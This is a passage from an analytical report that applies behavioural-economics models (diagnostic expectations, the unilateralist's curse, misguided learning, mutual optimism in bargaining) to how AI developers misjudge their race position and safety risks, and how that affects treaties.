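The model builds on the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. People who use it overestimate how common a trait is in a group if the trait is much more common there than elsewhere. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) gives the example of hair colour in Ireland. About 10 percent of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1 percent of people worldwide. Red hair therefore comes to mind easily, and the model predicts that people will overestimate how many of the Irish have it. It also predicts that people will underestimate how many have dark brown hair, which is half of the Irish, because dark brown hair is even more common elsewhere.

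Bordalo and colleagues apply the same idea to forecasts. Instead of comparing two groups, a person compares the future as it looks after the news with the future as it looked before. Let new(x) be the correct probability of an outcome x after the news, and old(x) its correct probability before. The person acts as if the probability were

perceived(x) = new(x) × [new(x) / old(x)]^θ / Z,

where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The strength of the bias is θ. If θ is 0, the person has rational expectations.

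The formula becomes much simpler when the possible values follow a bell curve and the news moves the curve without changing its width:

perceived value = current rational estimate + θ × (current rational estimate − earlier rational estimate).

A person who overreacts to news changes their beliefs in the right direction but too far. They don't have to calculate anything to make this mistake. Bordalo and colleagues argue that memory produces it, because people recall the outcomes that the news has made more likely and forget the others.

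The overreaction also depends on how long the news will matter. Suppose leads in a race usually shrink by half within a year. News that adds 3 months to a developer's lead today should then add 1.5 months to its forecast of next year's lead, but with θ = 1 the developer adds 3. If leads always disappeared within a year, the news should not change the forecast, and the developer wouldn't change it. This distinguishes diagnostic expectations from simply assuming that trends continue.

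### Estimates of the bias

The best-documented estimate of θ comes from forecasts of credit spreads, which measure how much more interest risky companies pay than the government. Bordalo and colleagues used a survey of about 40 forecasters at financial institutions between 1999 and 2014. When the recent spread was one percentage point higher, the forecasters predicted that the next year's spread would be 0.65 points higher, but on average it was only 0.39 points higher. They were too optimistic when spreads were low, as in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and too pessimistic when spreads were high. These errors imply a θ of 0.91, which means the forecasters reacted to news almost twice as strongly as they should have.

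That figure is rough, because it comes from 64 quarters of data and assumes that the economy follows a very simple process. But *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) also estimated the bias, using professional forecasts of a range of economic variables, and got a value similar to those from other settings. *Real Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) set θ using the forecast errors of managers at listed American companies. Managers are a closer match for AI developers than financial forecasters, because they make investment decisions as well as forecasts.

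### A lead that seems to come and go

Bordalo and colleagues designed the model for investors who forecast the economy, so applying it to AI rivals who forecast each other is an extrapolation. Suppose that θ is 1 and a developer has good reason to think it is 6 months ahead. A successful training run raises the rational estimate to 9 months. A rival then releases an unexpectedly good system, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, and the rational estimate falls to 3 months.

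| Event | Rational estimate of the lead | Perceived lead, θ = 1 | Perceived lead, θ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| The training run succeeds | 9 months | 12 months | 11.7 months |
| The rival releases its system | 3 months | 3 months behind | 2.5 months behind |
| Nothing new happens | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

After the rival's release, the developer believes it has lost its lead when it hasn't. Diagnostic expectations therefore produce optimism after good news and alarm after bad news, but not permanent optimism. The errors average out to zero over time, as they would under rational expectations. But anyone who knows the latest news can predict which way the developer is wrong, which would be impossible under rational expectations.

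The last row suggests that a developer could avoid overreacting simply by waiting for one quiet period after a rival's release before changing its safety plans. It would then act on a lead of 3 months instead of a mistaken belief that it was behind.

Public news can't make both rivals think they are ahead. If the rival in the table sees the same events and has the same bias, it will believe it is 12 months behind and then 3 months ahead. The two developers always agree about who is leading, and they make the same errors. For both to be optimistic about their lead, each needs good news that the other hasn't heard.

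AI developers often have private news about the race, because they know about their own breakthroughs before anyone else does. Suppose two labs are level, and each makes a secret breakthrough that justifies raising its estimated lead from 0 to 3 months. With θ = 1, each lab overshoots by the full size of the change and believes it is 6 months ahead. When both publish, the rational estimates fall back to 0, but each lab overshoots again and believes it is 3 months behind, even though neither was ever ahead.

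### What confidence and alarm do to safety

In the one-shot race between two teams with an enmity of 1, lead optimism of 0.1 reduced the risk of disaster from 50 to 34 percent. The same method can be applied to alarm. If both teams underrate their own capability by 0.1, each puts its chance of winning at 40.5 percent, and a given cut in safety seems to add 90 percent as much to that chance as it does with correct beliefs. Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.405/0.9, or 0.45, and the risk rises from 50 to 55 percent.

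In this model, alarm therefore raises the risk of disaster less than the same amount of confidence lowers it. A team that expects to lose cares less about a disaster that would spoil its victory, so it is less careful. But it also expects to be too far behind at times for haste to help, which partly offsets this effect. If a race were equally likely to happen in a confident or an alarmed phase, the average risk would be about 45 percent, lower than with correct beliefs.

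That average is less reassuring in a long race, because developers can't always undo what they did while alarmed. If a lab skips six weeks of testing to answer a rival's release, it has already released an untested system by the time it realises it was ahead.

Overreaction to very bad news could also make one rival drop out of the race and another act recklessly. If the rational estimate falls from 9 months ahead to 3 months behind, a developer with θ = 1 believes it is 15 months behind. In a Tullock contest, a company that thinks it is so unlikely to win puts in less effort. A state that badly wants to avoid losing may instead deploy a risky system early, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, because it expects to lose if it waits.

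News about the danger works differently because both kinds of error push safety in the expected direction. Suppose good test results lower the rational estimate of the chance of disaster from 15 to 10 percent. The first formula applies because there are only two possible outcomes, disaster and safety, rather than a bell curve of outcomes. With θ = 1, the developer perceives a 6.5 percent chance of disaster. If an accident then raises the rational estimate from 10 to 20 percent, the developer perceives a 36 percent chance.

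After the good test results, the developer estimates the danger at about 65 percent of its true level. In the one-shot race, two teams that underestimated the danger by this proportion at every level of safety would take no precautions. After the accident, the developer estimates the danger at 180 percent of its true level, and the same misjudgment by both teams would raise their safety level from 0.50 to 0.94. This extra caution disappears once the accident is no longer news, so rivals would be unusually willing to agree on safety measures for only a short time after an accident.

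A single event can also make a developer underrate both its position and the danger. If a rival releases a powerful system and nothing goes wrong, the developer may overreact to the evidence that its lead is smaller and the danger lower than it thought. Both errors lead it to cut safety. If two teams each underrate their capability by 0.1 and perceive the danger as 80 percent of its true level, the risk in the one-shot race is 80 percent, compared with 59 percent if they instead overrate their capability by 0.1.

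### Rare disasters in calm times

People seem especially likely to neglect rare disasters when little has been going wrong. In an earlier model of financial crises by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Robert Vishny, investors ignore unlikely events altogether. They buy too much debt that looks safe, and its price collapses when they notice the risk again. Under diagnostic expectations, good news causes the neglect by making people underestimate the chance of a very bad outcome, and it also makes them overestimate the chance of a very good one.

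Bordalo and colleagues show how much overreaction to good news can lower the perceived risk of a disaster. Suppose results follow a bell curve, and a disaster is any result more than two standard deviations (a measure of the curve's width) below the true average. The true probability of a disaster is then 2.275 percent. If good news makes people overestimate the average by one standard deviation, they put the probability at 0.135 percent, about a seventeenth of its true value.

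In calm conditions the curve is narrow, so even a little excess optimism can produce this error. If the standard deviation were five times as large, the same excess optimism would reduce the perceived probability only from 2.275 percent to about 1.4 percent. People in a stable environment can therefore be nearly right about the most likely outcome and still badly underestimate the chance of a very bad one.

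A fixed safety limit makes such errors more harmful. Suppose a developer releases a system only if it puts the chance of disaster below 1 percent. It would hold back a system with a 2.275 percent risk if it judged the risk correctly, but release it if it put the risk at 0.135 percent. Bordalo and colleagues describe a similar problem in lending. If investors accept lower interest on debt that they consider safe, optimism moves some risky companies into the safe category. These companies' debt loses the most value when the optimism fades.

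In the basic model, people return to the correct estimate when there is no news, so a quiet period doesn't by itself make them neglect a risk. But a month without an accident can be good news, and developers can overreact to it. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, a dangerous technology causes a visible accident in 5 percent of months, and a safe one never does. After a year without accidents, the correct chance that the technology is dangerous is 11.9 percent. With θ = 1, a developer that compares this with last month's estimate perceives a chance of 11.4 percent, which is nearly correct. A developer that compares it with the estimate from a year ago perceives 6.8 percent.

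Serious neglect after a long calm therefore requires people to compare the present with a fairly distant past. Bordalo and colleagues allow for such slow-moving comparisons, but for simplicity their main model compares the present with the most recent period.

### Good news that every rival receives

Overreaction should be costly in cargo shipping, because companies must order ships in advance, demand rises and falls, and every competitor sees the same high prices. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as grain and ore. When ships were earning a lot, used ships became expensive and companies ordered many new ones, but people who invested in ships at those times tended to get low returns.

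Greenwood and Hanson explain this by two mistakes. Companies expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does, and they partly overlook that their competitors are ordering ships too. The new ships then compete for the same cargoes and bring earnings down. In the working-paper version, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) found that their model needed both mistakes to match the data, but that modest errors were enough to cause dramatic excess swings in prices and investment.

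L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh (2025), in *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*, put the neglect of competitors into a model of a whole economy. Each company takes its own investment as a guide to everyone else's, but moves that guess towards the normal level:

perceived investment by others = ω × own investment + (1 − ω) × normal investment.

With ω = 1, companies correctly expect others to respond as they do, and with ω = 0 they expect no response. After good news about productivity, companies invest too much. They later find more capital than they expected, and investment falls below its efficient level. L'Huillier and colleagues quote a former head of Disney's film studios, who explained that many big-budget films open on the same weekend because each studio is pleased with its own story and marketing departments and forgets that the others are thinking the same way.

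In an AI race, this mistake can cause lead optimism even when the news helps every lab equally. Suppose three equal labs learn that larger models work better than expected, and each increases its spending by 50 percent. If ω is one half, each lab expects its rivals to increase theirs by only 25 percent. In a Tullock contest, each lab then estimates its chance of winning at 1.5/(1.5 + 2.5), or 37.5 percent, though its actual chance is still one third. The three estimates add up to 112.5 percent. With complete neglect, each lab would estimate its chance at about 43 percent.

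The analogy is limited because the companies in L'Huillier and colleagues' model are so small that none can affect the others by itself, while leading AI labs watch each other closely and often announce their spending. A rival's new data centre should therefore be harder for a lab to overlook than orders spread across dozens of competitors would be for a shipping company. Labs seem more likely to neglect what their rivals keep secret, such as how much computing power each has moved from serving customers to research.

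### What people compare the news with

In *Why Diagnostic Expectations Cannot Replace REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), Frydman and Frydman (2022) object that the overreaction comes from the simple formula's assumption that people compare the current rational estimate with an earlier one. But Kahneman and Tversky wrote that representativeness has "no general definition", because it depends on how people interpret their situation.

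In a laboratory, experimenters can influence what comparison participants make. Kahneman and Tversky's most famous experiment described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who had campaigned for progressive causes as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description encouraged participants to compare Linda with women who had no such history. An economist studying a market has no similar way to know or choose what comparison the participants have in mind.

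In the race example, the training run raises the rational estimate of the lead from 6 to 9 months, but the developer might compare the new estimate with the 12-month lead it had a year ago. With θ = 1, it would perceive a lead of 9 + (9 − 12) = 6 months, and the good news would have no effect. Frydman and Frydman build an alternative in which people compare the news with forecasts from a mistaken model of the world, and overreact in some periods and underreact in others.

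This objection weakens the claim that people always overreact, but it doesn't show that they react correctly. A modeller of AI developers therefore needs evidence about the comparison as well as about θ. Internal forecasts from before and after a rival's release would provide some.

News often also makes people less uncertain. Frydman and Frydman restate a general formula by Gennaioli and Shleifer that covers this case, and a refinement called smooth diagnostic expectations develops the same idea. Suppose the training run raises the estimated lead from 6 to 9 months and lowers the standard deviation of that estimate from 6 to 4.2 months. With θ = 1, the developer perceives a lead of 10 months, rather than the 12 it would perceive if the standard deviation had stayed at 6. It overreacts less, but it also believes the standard deviation is only 3.5 months. It thinks it has a 0.2 percent chance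 of being behind, when the correct figure is 1.7 percent. Overreaction can therefore cause overprecision, which Moore and Healy's theory left unexplained.

### Evidence that people underreact

Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that inflation forecasts respond to news too slowly, which other economists explain by people's limited attention. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* offers a way to reconcile this with the evidence of overreaction. Individual forecasters usually overreact to their own information, but the average of their forecasts underreacts.

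Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts, because each sees only part of the evidence. Suppose a true value rises by 10, and each forecaster gets a signal of the change. The signals are correct on average, but each is so noisy that a rational forecaster would revise by only 30 percent of it. With θ = 1, forecasters revise by 60 percent, twice as much as their own signals justify, yet the average forecast rises by 6 instead of 10.

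If AI labs are like these forecasters, each lab may overreact to its own safety tests while the industry as a whole underreacts to the combined evidence. Sharing test results would help with the underreaction, because a lab that saw everyone's results would have good reason to revise its beliefs further. But it would not fix a lab's tendency to overreact to new information.

A lab could check its past forecasts for overreaction. It is overreacting if its estimates of its lead usually prove too high after it raises them and too low after it lowers them. It is underreacting if the true lead usually turns out to have moved further than its estimate did. A lab that overrates its lead by the same amount whatever the news is permanently optimistic, and diagnostic expectations don't explain its mistake.

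## Why optimistic beliefs survive

Optimism can persist permanently in an AI race because competition does not reliably eliminate developers that make serious mistakes, and experience does not reliably correct the others. Competition can leave the decision to the most optimistic developer, or even reward its optimism, and a developer can draw the wrong conclusion from experience.

### The most optimistic developer acts first

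Developers can be unbiased on average and still act, as a group, as if they were optimists. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, and each estimates the action's value with a random error. If the action is harmful, anyone who overestimates its value enough will still take it. This is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. A person acting alone then takes the action 16 percent of the time, but at least one of five people does so 58 percent of the time.

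As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further from it. If the errors follow a bell curve, the higher of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of five is 1.16 above.

Suppose five labs could each release a system with a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. Their estimates are right on average, but an error of one standard deviation halves or doubles the odds. The most optimistic lab will typically put the chance at about 7 percent, roughly half the true figure, even though a survey of all five labs would show no bias. The table shows what happens if a lab is willing to release any system it thinks has less than a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster.

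| Who decides | Chance of release if the true risk is 15% | Chance of release if the true risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | 25% | 86% |
| Any of five labs | 77% | Over 99% |
| Any of five labs, each correcting for the curse | 16% | 96% |
| A majority of five labs | 11% | 98% |

A careful lab can correct for the curse without talking to its rivals. Its decision matters only if the others hold back, so it should judge the danger as if its own estimate were the most optimistic of the five. In this example, it should raise its estimate by 1.16 standard deviations, from 5 percent to about 10.5 percent. Sensible bidders in an auction make the same kind of correction when they bid less than they think the prize is worth. The correction prevents most of the dangerous releases and hardly any of the safe ones.

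Holding back works much less well if only one lab does it. If the other four carry on as before, the chance that somebody releases the dangerous system falls only from 77 to 70 percent. A lab that holds back may also lose the race to a lab that doesn't. Bostrom and colleagues' model doesn't include this risk, because nobody in it gains by acting first.

The curse is weaker when the labs make the same errors. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, such as a flawed test they all use, the most optimistic lab overrates safety by 0.82 standard deviations instead of 1.16. But a majority vote also gives less protection against shared errors.

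Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that many people in history who acted against the judgement of their peers did good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this objection. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. The second reply offers little reassurance about an AI race, where the wish to be first already pushes labs to act too soon.

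Selection also works inside a single lab. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, points out that someone who picks the action that looks most likely to succeed will probably pick one whose chances they have overestimated. Suppose a lab chooses among five equally good safety methods. If its errors are independent, it will overrate the method it picks by 1.16 standard deviations on average. A rival that makes independent estimates will also overrate its pick, which will probably be a different method. Neither lab has any particular reason to overrate the other's choice, so each will tend to believe that its own precautions are better. In Tan's model, that belief made both players deploy early.

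A lab can avoid this error by lowering its estimate of the method it ranks highest, and lowering it more when its estimates are noisier. Van den Steen's agents don't do this because they start from different prior beliefs and each trusts its own.

### Learning the wrong lesson

A lab that overrates itself will get worse results than it expects. It could conclude that it isn't as good as it thought, or it could blame something else. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models a person who overestimates their own ability, is certain of that estimate, and uses results only to learn about outside conditions.

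Suppose a lab tests its systems together with a partner company and decides how much of the work to hand over. Both companies have a skill of 0, on a scale where 0 is average, but the lab is sure that its own skill is 2. It starts with the correct belief about its partner. The result of the testing is

lab's skill + partner's skill − 0.5 × |work handed over − partner's skill|,

so the lab should hand over an amount that matches its partner's skill. The table follows the lab if it collects plenty of results in each round before it changes anything.

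| Round | Work handed over | Result the lab expects | Actual result | New belief about the partner's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −1.3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Long run | −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The lab blames its partner for the first disappointing result and takes back some of the work. This makes the results worse, so the lab blames its partner even more. Its estimate of its partner's skill stops changing at −4, because the results then match its predictions exactly. The lab sees no reason to go back to handing over the original amount, although it would then get a result of 0 instead of the −4 it would expect.

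The long-run outcome is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, introduced for players whose picture of the world may be wrong. Each player considers a set of possible accounts of how its actions lead to results, and the true account may not be in the set. Two conditions must hold:

- Each player's choices are the best ones given its belief.
- Its belief is the account in its set that best fits the results its choices actually produce.

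The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single action, this is the sum over all possible results y of

true(y) × ln[true(y)/account(y)],

where true(y) is the real probability of a result and account(y) is the probability under the account. It is zero only if the account predicts the results perfectly. The lab's set contains every possible skill for its partner but only one for itself, which is wrong. Even so, the account with a partner at −4 has a divergence of zero, so more data of the same kind will never change the lab's mind. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players with mistaken models keep updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

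Higher stakes make the lab's mistake worse. If each point of mismatch lowers the result by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the lab ends up estimating its partner's skill at −10. Its bad decisions now do more damage, so it needs a lower estimate of its partner's skill to explain the results.

The same bias does little harm in other situations. If the lab couldn't change how much work it handed over, it would still underrate its partner, but the results would stay at 0. If only the two companies' combined skill mattered, the lab's mistakes about itself and its partner would cancel out, and it would make the right choices. Underconfidence also does less damage. A lab that put its own skill at −2 would at first get better results than it expected and hand over too much work. The worse results that followed would then pull back its estimate of its partner, which would settle at 1.3. The lab would lose 0.7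 points, compared with 2 for the overconfident lab.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) tested the theory on 171 men, mostly students. They took an IQ test and estimated how they ranked. They then had four tries at guessing a hidden number between −10 and 10, and the feedback after each guess depended on the number, the accuracy of the guess and the participant's true rank. The 79 overconfident participants overrated their rank by about 30 percentiles. They were given no reason to start anywhere but zero, yet on average their second guess was 3.7 too low, their third 4.2 and their fourth 4.5, though the difference between the third and fourth could have been chance. The effect was about 40 percent smaller than the theory predicts, partly because some people corrected their view of their ability. Almost 80 percent of the overconfident participants were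 still overconfident at the end.

The drift was weaker in a second experiment, where the feedback depended on another person's rank, so the mistake seems to persist because of pride. A lab may therefore find it easier to admit that a purchased tool is bad than that its own safety team is. Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, also found misdirected learning, but much less of it. Their participants took five quizzes, which a computer marked too harshly, and estimated what share of correct answers it accepted. Learning lowered overconfident people's estimates by only 5 percentage points over the experiment.

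Lemoine (2025) shows that even rational learners misjudge their own ability on average, and that the direction of the error depends on how predictable the results of their efforts are. If working harder makes results much less predictable, overconfidence lasts longer than underconfidence, because confident people work harder and then learn less from the results. This could apply to labs that attempt larger and stranger projects when they are confident.

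All these learners misread the results they get, but a lab in a race model never gets to learn from a disaster, because a disaster ends the race. A lab that is still learning has therefore seen only safe outcomes. Suppose a lab thinks it equally likely that each release carries a 5 percent or a 15 percent chance of disaster. After ten safe releases, it should be 75 percent confident that the chance is 5 percent. If the chance is actually 15 percent, a lab has only a 20 percent chance of getting that far, but every lab that does will have become more optimistic, and so further from the truth, without any error of reasoning. Smaller accidents can provide the missing feedback, but only if they have the same causes as the disaster.

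### When a bias pays

Optimism may also last because it helps the optimist. In the one-shot race, a lead optimist's known bias made its rival more careful. Heller and Winter study which biases can last when both players may have one. In their biased-belief equilibrium, each player has a rule that turns its rival's actual strategy into a possibly wrong belief about that strategy. Each player plays its best reply to that belief, and neither could get a higher true payoff by switching rules.

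Wishful thinking about how favourably a rival will behave survives in several common kinds of game, including price competition. In some lopsided contests, pessimism survives instead. Biased beliefs about a rival have no effect if one of the players has an action that is best whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma between two countries that can accelerate AI development.

*What to maximize if you must* (2007) proves more generally that in almost every game, a player benefits from some amount of almost any distortion in how it sees its payoffs. A small distortion barely lowers the player's payoff directly, because the player's choice is still close to the best one, but the rival's reaction can raise that payoff by much more. In the one-shot race, the payoff of a team with lead optimism of 0.1 would fall from 0.250 to 0.243 if its rival didn't react. When the rival sees the bias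 and takes more care, the payoff rises to 0.276.

The benefit disappears if the rival can't see the bias, but *What to maximize if you must* finds that distortions can survive even when rivals observe them imperfectly. Labs reveal some of their confidence through their publications, hiring and spending, but they have reasons to exaggerate it, so a rival may not believe what it sees.

In the same race, a team's safety optimism hurt both teams but hurt its rival more. Lead optimism helped both teams but also helped the rival more. Lead optimism should therefore spread if developers copy whatever would raise their own payoff, and safety optimism should spread if investors and staff move to whichever developer is doing better than its rival. A shared disaster makes the second case worse because it hurts the careful developer as much as the careless one, so it doesn't drive the careless one out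 of the market.

Overconfidence can also benefit a player when nobody can see it. In a model that Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published in 2011, two players each decide whether to claim a prize worth r. A player that claims alone gets the prize. If both claim, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger player wins the prize. Each player claims if it thinks it is stronger, but it is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its rival's strength by a fixed amount.

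A little overconfidence changes a player's behaviour only in close calls:

- If the player is ahead by slightly less than the size of the error, an unbiased player would claim half the time and an overconfident one always claims. The rival claims half the time and would lose a fight, so each extra claim is worth r − c/2.
- If the player is behind by slightly more than the size of the error, an unbiased player would never claim and an overconfident one claims half the time. The rival always claims, so each extra claim costs c.

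The two situations are about equally common. A little overconfidence therefore spreads in an unbiased population if r − c/2 is greater than c, or equivalently, if the prize r is more than one and a half times the cost of a fight c. If the prize is 10, it spreads when a fight costs 4 but not when it costs 8.

Overconfidence helps only when players are uncertain of each other's strength, because with perfect information it would only lead them into fights they were bound to lose. The condition is harder to meet in an AI race if c includes a developer's share of a possible disaster. The model covers only lead optimism, since the players know the value of c.

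*On the Evolutionary Emergence of Optimism* finds that optimists can take over a population in many games of competition and cooperation, but only if they are "cautiously" optimistic. A bias that fails at first does not always die out. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that people with a mistaken model of the world can do worse than realists when they are rare and better when they are common. What they learn depends on whom they interact with, and interacting mainly with each other can lead them to more useful beliefs.

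All these arguments require a large population and many rounds, while an AI race has a few developers and perhaps one round. They are more convincing as explanations of where optimistic founders come from. Someone who has succeeded in business or politics may have been rewarded many times for overconfidence, in contests where failure did little harm, before having to judge a technology whose failure would be serious.

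### Pleasant beliefs

People may also be optimistic because they enjoy it. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who get pleasure from expecting a good future but make worse decisions if their expectations are wrong. A small bias leaves them better off overall, because the pleasure grows in proportion to the bias while the loss from worse decisions grows roughly with its square. Halving a bias therefore halves the pleasure but cuts the loss to about a quarter.

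The size of the bias depends on how much of the harm from a mistake falls on the person who makes it. If a bias of size x gives a person pleasure gx and does them harm cx², the best bias for them is g/(2c). A person who bears only half the harm will choose twice the bias. A developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster it causes, so it has a reason to be more wishful about safety than about things like its budget, where it bears the full loss from its own errors.

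In *Motivated Beliefs in Coordination Games*, Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi (2022) apply the idea to players who see the same public news and can choose, within limits, how reliable they think it is. Reliable news helps a player judge the situation, but everyone reacts to it, so any error in the news moves all the players together. Depending on the game, believing that the news is reliable can therefore be pleasant or unpleasant. In some games, identical players end up disagreeing. If most players dismiss the news, its errors affect their actions less, and trusting it becomes more attractive to the rest. Labs that read the same published safety test could therefore reach opposite views of how much it proves, even if they started with the same opinion and none of them has private information.

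Banerjee and colleagues also find that players tend to overrate the reliability of their own private information. A wishful lab would therefore trust its internal tests too much, regardless of how it viewed published ones. The bias shrinks as people care more about results and less about how they feel while anticipating them, and it disappears if they care only about results. Wishful thinking is therefore a better explanation for beliefs about a distant or unlikely disaster than for beliefs about next month's product, where a mistake soon harms the person who made it.

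## Arms-control bargaining between optimistic rivals

The rivals in the models so far could only race, but real rivals can also negotiate limits on the race. Their optimism affects which terms they accept and whether they comply. Lead optimism made the one-shot race safer, but it can also prevent an agreement that would have been safer still.

### The bargaining range

Political scientists have long studied the similar problem of why states fight wars. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states would both be better off if they agreed beforehand to roughly the outcome they expected from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what prevents such agreements.

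In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. If they don't agree, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. These divisions form the bargaining range, which is the set of agreements that every party prefers to fighting. The range here is $40 wide, equal to the two states' combined cost of fighting.

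Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the losses from fighting are cA for A and cB for B, measured as shares of the prize. A will then accept any share of at least p − cA, and B will concede up to p + cB.

Mutual optimism means that the rivals' estimated chances of winning add up to more than one. If A puts its chance at pA and B puts its own at pB, their demands fit within the prize only if

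pA + pB − 1 ≤ cA + cB.

In the $100 example, the bargaining range closes when the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent. A more costly war would raise this threshold. If each state gives itself a 60 percent chance, each demands at least $40 and the range shrinks to $20. If each is certain of victory, each demands at least $80 and no division can satisfy both.

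Negotiations can fail for reasons other than optimism. Fearon stresses that states have an incentive to lie about their strength to get better terms, and that a state may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement after the balance of power shifts. AI developers have both problems, so a failed negotiation between them would not prove that they were optimists.

### A race treaty

In this report's own illustration, two rivals can race or sign a treaty. The winner of a race gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but a disaster leaves both with 0. The treaty still carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, so it is worth 0.95 in total, which the rivals can divide as they like.

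Each rival demands at least what it expects from racing, which is its perceived chance of winning times its perceived chance of avoiding a disaster. A deal is possible if the two minimum demands add up to no more than 0.95. In the table, both rivals are equally confident of winning and see the same risk of disaster.

| Each rival's beliefs about a race | Demand of each | Both demands | Room for a deal | Chance of detection needed for compliance |
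|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 50% chance of winning, 30% risk of disaster | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 64% |
| Lead optimism: 60% chance of winning | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 80% |
| Safety optimism: 20% risk of disaster | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 81% |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.96 | None | No treaty to keep |

The deal holds under either lead optimism or safety optimism alone, but fails under both together. The two partly cancelled out in the one-shot race, but here they reinforce each other because both make racing look more attractive.

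The margin in the last row is small, and it depends on the rivals judging the treaty's risk correctly. If they estimated every risk at two thirds of its true size, including the risk under the treaty, they would value the agreement at 0.967, just enough to make signing possible.

If only one rival makes both mistakes, it demands 0.48 and its rival demands 0.35, so many divisions would satisfy both. But an equal split would give each side 0.475, slightly less than the optimist demands. A treaty could therefore succeed if it favoured the optimist, but not if it imposed the same limits on both sides.

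The last column concerns cheating. Suppose the rivals have agreed on an equal split and one races in secret. If nobody notices, the cheater is sure to win unless there is a disaster, so undetected cheating is worth 0.70 with correct beliefs. If inspectors catch it, the treaty collapses and an ordinary race follows, which is worth 0.35. A rival therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of detection is at least 64 percent.

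Either kind of optimism raises that figure to about 80 percent. A lead optimist worries less about getting caught, because it expects to do well in the race that follows. A safety optimist sees less danger in racing, whether secretly or openly. Optimists who manage to sign a treaty therefore need better inspections to keep it than unbiased rivals do.

The table assumes that a race is equally dangerous whatever the rivals believe. In the one-shot race, however, the danger depends on how careful the teams choose to be, and this changes the result for safety optimism. With correct beliefs and an enmity of 1, each team expects a payoff of 0.25 from racing, so the two demands add up to 0.50. Teams that perceive 80 percent of the risk cut safety so much that they expect disaster 60 percent of the time. They therefore expect less from racing than unbiased teams do, and their demands add up to only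 0.40. A moderate underestimate of the danger can thus make a treaty easier to sign.

Lead optimism has the opposite effect. Teams that overrate their capability by 0.1 expect to win more often and also expect a safer race, so their demands rise to 0.79. When they overrate it by about 0.15, their demands exceed 0.95 and no deal is possible. The race that follows has a 25 percent risk of disaster, compared with 50 percent for a race between unbiased teams and 5 percent under the treaty that unbiased teams could have signed. In this example, lead optimism of this size therefore lowers the risk if a treaty was never possible and raises it if one was.

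### Whether rational rivals can fight out of optimism

A rival's refusal to sign an arms-control agreement is evidence about its strength. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that if rivals have a common prior, this evidence prevents mutual optimism from causing a war.

A bet illustrates the argument. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to bet, the higher roll wins, and each pays a small fee for playing. Someone who thought only about their own roll would bet with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob bets only with those numbers, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should bet only with a 5 or 6. Bob reasons the same way, so a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only sixes, which always tie, so both players would pay the fee and win nothing. In equilibrium, nobody bets, whatever they roll.

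Fey and Ramsay prove the same for war, assuming mainly that both sides must stand firm for a war to start and that either side can always choose a settlement instead. Like Alice, a state that sees its rival preparing to fight should conclude that the rival has good private information. The result holds even for some leaders who reason badly, such as those who ignore unpleasant news or don't notice what a lack of news implies.

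In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar reply that the conclusion depends entirely on the second assumption, because it lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. They use a standard bargaining model in which one state makes a single offer and the other accepts it or goes to war.

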